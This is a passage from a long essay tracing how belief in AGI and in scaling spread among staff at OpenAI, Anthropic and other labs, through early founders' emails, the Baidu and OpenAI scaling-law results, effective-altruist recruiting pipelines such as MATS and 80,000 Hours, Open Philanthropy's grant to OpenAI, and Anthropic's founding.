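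Accepting even a large pay cut to join OpenAI is weak evidence of what a researcher thought about AGI. OpenAI offered excellent colleagues, no shareholders and the freedom to publish, all of which could appeal to someone who thought AGI was a century away. In January 2016 Sutskever, the research director, told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Some early staff may therefore have joined because of a policy that he already expected to end.

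Two years later Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. He was chief technology officer and was asking for money, so he had a reason to say this. But if he was right, the people leaving wanted higher salaries, and there is no reason to think they were mostly doubters.

### AGI in the public documents

OpenAI was more cautious in public than its founders were in private. In June 2015, Altman proposed creating the first general AI. In the launch statement six months later, Brockman and Sutskever referred only to "human-level AI" and described OpenAI as a research institution that would be ready to put everyone's interests first when such AI arrived. A researcher could have read the statement as an advertisement for a well-funded and unusually open laboratory.

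By about the middle of 2017, OpenAI was open about its belief in AGI on its website. On an undated mission page from when it had 60 staff (Sutskever counted 55 that July), it called AGI "the most significant technology ever created by humans" and gave its mission as building it safely. It planned to "influence the conditions under which AGI is created" by staying at the front of the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, made a grant to OpenAI the same year. Applicants now knew what OpenAI believed, so they were probably more likely to share its beliefs than applicants in 2015.

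In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter that set out commitments based on its mission. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the ability to do practically any cognitive task, since a machine could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at things nobody pays for. The charter also contains the plainest early version of the fourth founding belief. OpenAI wrote that policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient", so it had to be at the cutting edge of what AI could do.

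One clause in OpenAI's charter limited that ambition by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. Typically, this would apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is hard to explain as marketing, since it committed OpenAI to give up being first to AGI, the goal it was raising money to reach. But the promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles omits the pledge and mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026).

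The charter says only that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". But that January, Brockman had told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, but potential donors were hearing about a ten-year timeline that the public was not, so the public documents probably understate how soon some of the founders expected AGI.

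The charter also affected employees' pay after they joined, which depended on how well they adhered to it, according to a 2020 article by the journalist Karen Hao that Slashdot quotes. Anyone who privately doubted the mission therefore had a financial reason to hide it. But OpenAI did not mention bigger networks in the charter. It wrote only that it anticipated needing "substantial resources", which might equally have meant salaries or computers.

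### From better ideas to bigger computers

Sutskever had better grounds than most people for trusting large neural networks, because he had helped build AlexNet as a graduate student in Toronto. In *The OpenAI Mission*, published in March 2019, he and Brockman each described how they came to the work. Sutskever recounted spending 16 years on deep learning, watching it grow from marginal to central, and realising that AGI might arrive within his lifetime. He was already a believer when he joined OpenAI, which looks like selection, but he had become one through exposure to deep learning at a university and at Google.

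Sutskever did not yet believe in scaling in early 2016. Musk suggested that February that linking many large networks together might be the right approach, and that getting machines to grasp concepts "doesn't sound super hard". Sutskever disagreed, writing that researchers could not build human-level AI because they lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought massive clusters of computers were worth having, "but they play a less important role".

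In June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Large clusters had once been useful mainly for running many separate experiments, he argued, and this helped so little that a university lab could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. He concluded that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger than before to be competitive.

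OpenAI found that adding processor cores improved its program for Dota 2, a battle game usually played five against five. The program learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Even for the simplified one-against-one version, each experiment used more than 1,000 cores. Sutskever asked for ten times as many graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, within one or two months.

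In July he made a general case for computing power. Neural networks were among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, and he thought the previous five years had shown that they were right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He still thought several key ideas were missing, including how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another. But if researchers had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". Like Legg's similar argument of 2001, this falls short of the scaling belief.

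In that email, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, that AIs would consistently win programming competitions, and that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of August. All three predictions missed their dates. He also thought that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. For the next year, he asked for 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, which would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs.

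On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's Dota program beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". Talks about a for-profit company followed. OpenAI has since said that its 2017 research, especially on Dota, made it realise it would need billions of dollars for computing.

OpenAI gave that explanation while defending itself against a lawsuit over its move away from being a pure non-profit, so it had a reason to make the move sound unavoidable. Emails from the time support its claim that it needed more and more computing power, though the sums discussed rose in stages. In late August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100 million, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. By December 2018 Musk was telling them to find "billions per year immediately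 or forget it".

Everyone in the argument also had a stake in the conclusion. If AGI needed huge amounts of hardware, then Brockman and Sutskever needed a company, in which they would own shares. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, went further than either of them in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that computing power would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" to reach AGI, since the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's revenue to fund its work. All of them agreed that computing power was the bottleneck, though they disagreed about who should pay for it. Their conflicting interests make their agreement a little more convincing, and the Dota team had measured at least part of what they agreed on.

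The Dota results seem to have changed minds among the staff as well. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, relayed from a conversation with Altman that the program's sharp improvement was apparently making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. This account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but it dates from the time and describes existing staff shortening their timelines after seeing a result, as the exposure explanation predicts.

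### Amodei and speech recognition at Baidu

Dario Amodei came to the scaling belief by a different route, before he worked at OpenAI. He had trained in physics, then switched to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that while studying tumour proteins at Stanford, he came to feel that biology's problems were "beyond human scale". He thought understanding them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI, which he had not yet spent much time building, seemed to him the only technology that might do the work of that many people.

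In November 2014 Amodei joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where Andrew Ng had $100 million to spend on AI. The team was unsure about an applicant from biology. Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him because he was evidently a very good programmer. By that account, the team was not looking for someone who believed in scaling.

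Amodei recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the prevailing view at the time was that "we don't have the algorithms we need to succeed". In his first project, on speech recognition, he made the networks bigger, gave them more layers and trained them on more data, and they kept improving. "I saw these very smooth trends," he told Kantrowitz. The Baidu team published a paper reporting that larger models recognised speech better. Diamos calls the relationship between scale and performance the most significant discovery he has seen in his life.

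Amodei was new to the field, so he had less invested in clever algorithms than researchers who had spent their careers designing them. That may have made the pattern easier for him to accept. It also means that we cannot infer from his experience how a committed sceptic would have responded to the same graphs.

He later gave more than one date for when he became convinced of scaling. He noticed the pattern in speech recognition in 2014. He told Fridman that he saw language as the right place to apply it only after seeing results from GPT-1, which he dated to 2017, although OpenAI released that model in 2018. When a16z asked what had made him confident that scaling would hold, he named GPT-2, from 2019. These accounts could all be true if his belief grew in steps. He gave them from memory while running a company whose value depended on scaling, but the Baidu paper does not depend on his memory.

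Amodei attended the dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park where Musk gathered researchers to discuss a rival to Google. He could have joined OpenAI at the beginning, but he was unsure about the new organisation and went to Google's AI team instead. He moved to OpenAI in 2016, after ten months at Google, and worked on safety.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that sped up training and made much larger models practical. OpenAI used it for GPT, a model that learned to predict the next piece of text in a long series of documents. GPT-2 was essentially the same model, about ten times larger, and it could paraphrase, write and answer questions somewhat coherently. Until then Brockman had regarded self-play as OpenAI's credible path to AGI. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that they would consider that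 research complete after one more Dota tournament, and that work on language was going fast. OpenAI's leaders still believed in large experiments, but had shifted their focus from self-play to language.

In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers expressed that belief as a formula. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers on text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The models ranged in size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team also varied the amount of computation and the amount of text, which ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Jared Kaplan was a physicist, and Amodei was the paper's last author.

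They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

When neither data nor computation held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

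L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

- L is the loss on text that the model did not see in training.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only convert tokens and their positions into numbers.
- 8.8 × 10¹³ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their measurements. It depends on how they divided text into tokens.
- 0.076 is the exponent, which determines how quickly the loss falls as the model grows.

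The formula gives a loss of about 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters and about 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. Multiplying the parameters by ten always multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), a cut of about 16%. A loss of 2.74 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 15.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.30 to choosing among 10.

The loss fell steadily but slowly as models grew. Doubling the parameters reduced it by about 5%, and halving it would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. Similar laws held for data and computation. The network's shape, such as how many layers it had for a given number of parameters, made little difference within a wide range. This finding favored people with money for computers over those who had spent years perfecting the shape.

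The team also estimated how best to use a larger computing budget, but their estimate was wrong. They recommended that a lab with ten times the computation make its model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. They tested this at DeepMind by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation on far less text. The correction changed the recommended balance between model size and text, but not the main claim that loss falls predictably with scale.

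OpenAI bet on these trends with GPT-3, which it released in 2020. The model was about 100 times larger than GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Kantrowitz reports that OpenAI put Amodei in charge and gave the project 50% to 60% of the company's computing power. Like the terms on which Hassabis sold DeepMind, this commitment is good evidence of belief because it required a sacrifice. GPT-3 wrote code, summarised and translated well enough to surprise independent researchers.

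The formula had not predicted those abilities. It implies that the growth in parameters alone would make GPT-3's loss at most about 30% lower than GPT-2's, and it does not cover translation or programming. Amodei told Patel that researchers can sometimes forecast the loss to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to forecast when a model will learn arithmetic or start to code. To conclude from the scaling law that scaling leads to AGI, a person must also expect lower loss to keep bringing new abilities until the model can do practically everything. GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave people reason to expect this, but the 2020 measurements could not establish it.

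The success of scaling also made the danger more pressing for Amodei. Jack Clark, who worked closely with him at OpenAI, told Kantrowitz that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work". Clark added that anyone who assumes a system will become as smart as a person can hardly avoid worrying about safety.

### How far OpenAI's staff agreed by 2020

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Half of them thought it likely within 15 years, according to Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*. That was a bold view in a field where many still doubted that AGI was possible. But the vote was partly a social event, and the estimates differed widely. The other half of the lab did not expect AGI by 2035, so if OpenAI was selecting staff for short timelines, it was not doing so strictly.

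Hao described two theories about how to reach AGI. One held that the necessary techniques already existed and only needed to be scaled up and combined, and the other that AGI would require something entirely new. Most researchers held views somewhere between the two, while OpenAI worked almost exclusively on the first theory. The lab's research focus does not show what each employee believed, but someone who accepted a job there in 2020 was agreeing to work on that theory.

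Altman and Musk believed in AGI before OpenAI existed, and Sutskever brought the same belief from his earlier work. The belief in scaling formed largely through research, first at Baidu and then at OpenAI. In the emails, Sutskever's emphasis shifts from ideas to computers within about sixteen months. Selection cannot explain how these people came to believe in scaling, because OpenAI had no scaling doctrine to select for in 2015.

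The way OpenAI allocated its computers can help explain why later recruits shared its belief in scaling. In the emails made public, nobody proposes asking applicants about scaling, and there may have been little need to. By the time of GPT-3, OpenAI was using more than half of its computers for one very large language model, and its research director sometimes disparaged projects he did not believe in. A researcher who thought AGI needed a new method could still apply, but would have to compete for the remaining computers. That researcher would probably be less likely to join or stay than someone who was excited by the scaling paper. Four of that paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and Amodei, soon co-founded Anthropic.

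## The route from effective altruism and rationalism into the labs

While OpenAI's researchers were becoming confident in scaling, effective altruists and rationalists were persuading students that AGI could be catastrophic and that preventing this was a good use of a career. Some of those students later took jobs at the labs. Self-selection explains their beliefs better than it explains those of most staff, because they usually had a view of AGI before a lab hired them.

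A student named Gabe followed nearly the whole route. When he arrived at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Harvard had no formal AI safety group, so he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such risks. He went to a long workshop in California and took a short course in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He also interned at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and became director of Harvard's new safety group. Then he applied to labs, and several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI.

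His story comes from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded many of the programmes Gabe and others went through. Bergal asked people whose work seemed important how they had come to do it, so the stories leave out everyone who started on this route and gave up.

### What a recruit learns on the way

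Many recruits begin with a book or a website. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent machines could be very hard to control. It came out before OpenAI existed, so it gave even readers with no opinion about AGI a reason to fear it years before anyone could tell them to expect it from larger language models. Marius Hobbhahn got a copy of the book in his first week at university in 2015. He took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

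Reading about AGI seems to have convinced people more reliably that it was dangerous than that it was coming soon. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads a fellowship called MATS, read LessWrong at school but did not expect AGI soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. Another recruit, Adam, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it would not come in his lifetime. At university he joined an AI safety reading group, made most of his close friends there, and grew more worried as language models improved. He held his belief before he took his job, but it could have come from either the progress in language models or his friends.

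Personal contact probably matters more than books. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including some lab employees, and asked for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers. Only 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% Bostrom's. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants and did not sample lab staff as a whole.

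People without a student group can take a course. BlueDot Impact began as a few reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, and more than 10,000 people have now taken its free online courses. Most start with AGI Strategy, which takes 25 to 40 hours and covers where AI is heading and what would make it go well. Students must think the subject is worth a week's work, but they don't have to be convinced that AGI is coming.

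A recruit can also come through 80,000 Hours while thinking that AGI will probably not arrive soon, as long as the chance seems too big to ignore. The organisation's *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares the forecasts of five groups of experts and concludes that AGI before 2030 is "within the range of expert opinion", though none of the forecasts is very reliable. It notes that the heads of AI companies, who give the earliest dates, are "obviously selected to be bullish". It also argues that if 30% of experts said an aeroplane would explode and 70% said it would not, the sensible response would be to treat the risk as serious.

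The next step is a funded fellowship, where recruits need firmer views. MATS, the largest, pairs each fellow with a mentor for twelve weeks. Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Fellows get a $15,000 stipend, free housing and $12,000 of computing, and about three-quarters stay on for another six to twelve months, according to MATS (2026). The programme accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. In its advice to them, MATS asks for people who are "genuinely committed" to making AI safe and want more than "a general career in AI". It expects applicants to know the main arguments about AI risk already, and recommends LessWrong and 80,000 Hours as preparation.

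### A test of beliefs about risk

An earlier version of the MATS application opened with general questions about motivation and interest in alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking.

An unsigned analysis that appears to come from inside the organisation, MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), compared the scores of about 2,200 applicants with the mentors' later choices:

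| Applicants by score | Average score | Share on at least one mentor's shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants who agreed most closely with the reference ordering were about four times as likely to be shortlisted as those who agreed least. This is unusually direct evidence of selection by belief on the way to the labs, though the effect is moderate. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant would agree more closely with the ordering than a randomly chosen applicant who was not shortlisted about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if agreement were unrelated to shortlisting. Among the 791 applicants who reached the last stage in the main research track, the figure was still 61%.

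Some of this may reflect knowledge or ability, since people who have read widely about AI risk can guess the expected order more easily and may also be better researchers. But a long record of involvement did not explain the result, because the number of safety courses and groups that applicants had joined predicted almost nothing. Contacts still helped, since MATS found in the wider review of its selection process that references from AI safety organisations predicted success better than any other kind. The analysis recommends keeping the ranking question as "a cheap and effective screen", and mentions an internal memo in favour of stricter filtering.

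### Where the fellows go

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. In 2025 it counted more than 200 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the RAND think tank and several other organisations. BlueDot Impact reports "hundreds" of graduates at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK institute combined. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, took a record 74 fellows in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind as one destination. None of these programmes gives the share of its graduates at each lab.

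In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used public profiles to estimate where 647 past participants in nine fellowships worked. Roughly 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay judged by eye which jobs counted as safety work and considers the figures rough.

High placement rates do not show that the fellowships changed anyone's career. Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, such as narrowly rejected applicants. In one survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People that keen might have entered the field anyway, in which case the placement rate mostly measures how well MATS chose them. Kidd replied that the programme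 mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and does not need to be the reason they get hired.

A lab that hires a MATS fellow gets someone who already takes AI risk seriously. The fellowship may have strengthened that belief, since fellows share an office, meals and housing with others who hold it.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Coefficient Giving pays for much of this route. It has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, and Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In March 2017 the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. That was roughly $167,000 a year for each of the lab's 60 or so researchers and engineers.

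Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the foundation's decision to fund OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a larger partnership. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from his role rather than the money.

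The foundation reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if it did, an organisation at the front of the field would probably have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. OpenAI justified its own work in much the same way. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would make safety research more respectable, improve career options for safety researchers, and connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford.

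Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the organisations most worth working with. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had taken part in that judgement, so its confidence in OpenAI may not have been independent. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, and he and his colleague Joe Carlsmith eventually joined Anthropic.

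Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI had little need for the money and mainly gained the approval of people worried about AI. In a later discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant, but would probably have had to raise money sooner. Another commenter objected that the results of ambitious AI research depend partly on luck, so more money buys more attempts.

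If the money made little difference, Hoffman's point about approval matters more. An effective altruist with a job offer from OpenAI in 2018 could see that a foundation at the centre of the movement had put its director on OpenAI's board. That probably made the job easier to accept, although nobody measured this.

### 80,000 Hours grows more cautious

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (June 2023) described lab work as an important option whose effects were hard to assess. The article, which also covered jobs outside safety, said that many roles had high potential to reduce risk and that staff might be able to shape a lab's approach to governance. It warned that some jobs could do substantial harm.

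A year later 80,000 Hours rewrote the article because events had made the organisation "more concerned" about such jobs, as it explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024). OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in 2023 and lost control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had since resigned, complaining of a lack of support. OpenAI had also threatened to take away former employees' shares if they criticised it.

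80,000 Hours changed "many roles" to "some roles" in its advice, and told readers that wanting to influence a company's culture should probably not be a major reason to join. It still recommended certain jobs in safety research, policy and security. It advised against most others, including training more powerful models, sales, marketing and fundraising, unless readers trusted the company enough to "feel awesome" about it being a force for good. It also advised anyone who joined to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

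In 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI, which it acknowledged was "taking a bet", so more of the people it advised would have to decide whether to work at a lab. By 2026 it was also addressing people who already did. Its *What should you do next?* tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Among its examples are two people who left OpenAI, Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

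80,000 Hours' current advice also gives some would-be lab researchers a reason to work elsewhere. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) argues that many people with the skills for research would do more good by recruiting and training others. Bergal applies the same argument to many of the newest recruits on Anthropic's safety teams. Neither source tells people worried about AI to stay out of the labs altogether, though many of their readers think such people should.

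### Should a worried person join?

Someone who wants to know whether an advanced model deceives people needs an advanced model to study. Lab employees have stronger models, more computing power and more experienced colleagues than outsiders do, and they can help write the rules for releasing a model. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which tied its precautions to what its models could do, led OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar policies within a year. Some jobs, such as protecting a dangerous model from theft, make the world safer even if the company is badly run.

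The opponents also think the models are dangerous, and conclude that careful people should not help to build them. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher will barely improve the odds. Building a safe superintelligence would take far more resources than building one that merely works, yet the labs spend most of their resources on making AI work. Nobody knows how large a model must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, so the essay calls all of this work "net irresponsible". A researcher who discovers something important about safety may also have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

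Safety research can speed up the AI race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, began as a way of controlling models, but it also made them much more useful as products, which attracts investment. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably accelerated the field, but still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance.

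People who join labs sometimes reply that somebody else would have taken the job. 80,000 Hours is not persuaded, because the person a company chooses will usually do the work better than the runner-up, and the high salaries are a sign that the companies are short of talent. One of its anonymous advisers made a better argument. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person working on powerful AI would add only a six-thousandth to the effort, but might learn enough to make a much bigger contribution to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning too, since people can use it to excuse almost any harmful job.

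Slowing down could also leave less time to study models that were nearly dangerous. If companies delayed building advanced models while the world's stock of chips kept growing, they might later make very rapid progress. Opponents of this argument can answer that the extra years would still be useful if governments and researchers used them well.

Much of the disagreement is over whether safety research can keep up with the models it studies. If it can, access to those models is very valuable, even if gaining it speeds up AI development somewhat. Otherwise, an excellent safety team may mostly reassure the public while its employer builds something the team cannot control. That question remains open, but the case for joining also depends on the job. It is fairly strong for security work and for research that requires the newest models, and much weaker for an engineer whose main task is to make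 the next model more capable, unless that engineer has good reason to think the company is safer than its rivals.

### Losing people at both ends

People who think AGI is impossible have little reason to spend a summer trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and would find it hard to convince MATS that they were committed. Most of them probably leave the route early. Some of the people most frightened of AI leave at the end, turning down a job at a lab because they think taking it would make things worse.

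In a hypothetical group of five friends, the estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The friend at 0% never applies for a fellowship, the one at 90% refuses to work for a lab, and the other three join one. The middle estimate is still 20%, and the average has fallen only from 33% to 25%, but the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved. A lab that surveyed these three would find moderate concern and might conclude that its hiring had not selected for any particular view.

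Staff who arrive by this route would agree most on the belief that careful people should build AGI. A person can finish a BlueDot course, or even a MATS fellowship, while thinking that the labs should shut down, but accepting a job at one usually requires some reason to think that working there is justified. The route selects less strongly for belief in scaling, which is not among MATS's stated requirements.

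80,000 Hours' advice allows a safety researcher to join a company whose leaders they distrust, because the research might reduce the danger those leaders create. Under the same advice, an engineer should join only with great confidence in the leaders. If effective altruists follow this advice, those on the engineering team will be the ones who trust the company most, while those on the safety team will vary more in how much they trust it.

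The filter may let some very worried people through, such as Coxon, who later protested against Anthropic, though his fears may have grown after he was hired. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues and pay can instead lead new employees to take the risks less seriously. It also warns that the staff who tell candidates about a company's good work "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions". Candidates who find those staff unconvincing can turn the offer down, which makes the next group of employees a little more alike.

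### How many lab staff came this way

The programmes train people mainly for safety research and policy. A salesperson, an accountant or a data centre engineer could join a frontier lab without having heard of LessWrong. Some graduates do take jobs outside safety. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on an earlier survey, two alumni described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But Clay counted only about 30 people outside the safety teams, across nine fellowships and all the frontier labs, which is a tiny number compared with the companies' workforces.

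No lab publishes how many of its employees came through this route, and no good independent count exists. The available numbers give only a rough idea of the scale. In 2025, the MATS programme counted about 200 of its alumni across eight or more leading organisations. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about 4% of the more than 5,000 people it employed by late 2026.

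The figure for BlueDot Impact is higher. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who have taken BlueDot's courses now work full-time in AI safety. Anthropic's staff and DeepMind's, which numbered about 2,400 in 2023, add up to some 7,400 people, not counting OpenAI. If half of BlueDot's 1,000 worked at the three labs, they would make up less than 7% of the labs' combined staff. Many of them may also have been MATS fellows, so adding the two programmes' figures together could count some people twice. But these figures leave out people who came through a student group or through reading alone, as well as course graduates in ordinary engineering jobs.

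A reasonable guess is that 2% to 10% of all staff at the three labs in 2026 came by this route. The share on their safety and policy teams must be much higher and could be more than half, but nobody has published the numbers.

In the early years, the route also supplied far too few people to staff a large company. Only a few dozen people worldwide worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, compared with more than a thousand in 2025. But a few dozen people could make a great difference to a new lab. Amodei and Christiano alone made up about 3% of OpenAI's research and engineering staff in 2017, and a company with seven founders, some with their own ties to effective altruism, could draw most of its first employees from the same circle.

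## Anthropic's founding and early hiring, 2020 to 2023

In late 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Dario had been vice president of research and had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, the lab that had done the most to act on the scaling belief. His reasons for leaving affected which colleagues joined him, and those colleagues helped choose Anthropic's first employees.

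### Why the founders left OpenAI

Amodei gave his own account in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He recalled that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted scaling, although many people inside and outside the lab did not. His group had also concluded that anyone building such an important technology had to get it right, but "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He would not go into detail. Former employees told Nolan that the founders also did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control something so powerful. Some mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Amodei.

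Anthropic markets itself as the safer company, so Amodei has a commercial reason to tell the story this way. But he cared about safety well before he had a rival product to sell. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI researcher Achiam described a meeting, apparently in early 2018, at which Musk wanted to rush towards AGI in case another company reached it first. Achiam called the plan reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety" (The American Bazaar, 2026). The trial was about Musk and OpenAI, so Achiam had no obvious reason to improve Amodei's reputation.

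Before GPT-3's training began, Amodei and his safety team feared that the model might reach the level of AGI, and their fear delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI for months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American news report. While OpenAI was still encouraging its researchers to share their work, Amodei pushed for reviews of "information hazards", findings that might be dangerous to publish. He made many of his team's code repositories and chat channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed them out on paper.

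GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI. The episode suggests that the team was sincere, since people rarely delay a billion dollars for appearances. Their fear also went beyond their experience, because they had seen GPT-2 and the early scaling curves but were afraid of a model that nobody had yet trained.

The most detailed account of the quarrels is a Wall Street Journal investigation that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in 2026. The reporters spoke to unnamed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. In autumn 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI might coordinate the AI companies and eventually connect them with the US government. From this, Brockman got the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei thought selling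 it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

Amodei stayed in 2018 after Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did the job badly, which Amodei felt contradicted the promise. Someone with no opinion on AGI could have made the same complaint about Altman's honesty, but a person will take a broken promise harder if they expect the boss to control the most powerful technology in history than if they expect him to run an ordinary software company.

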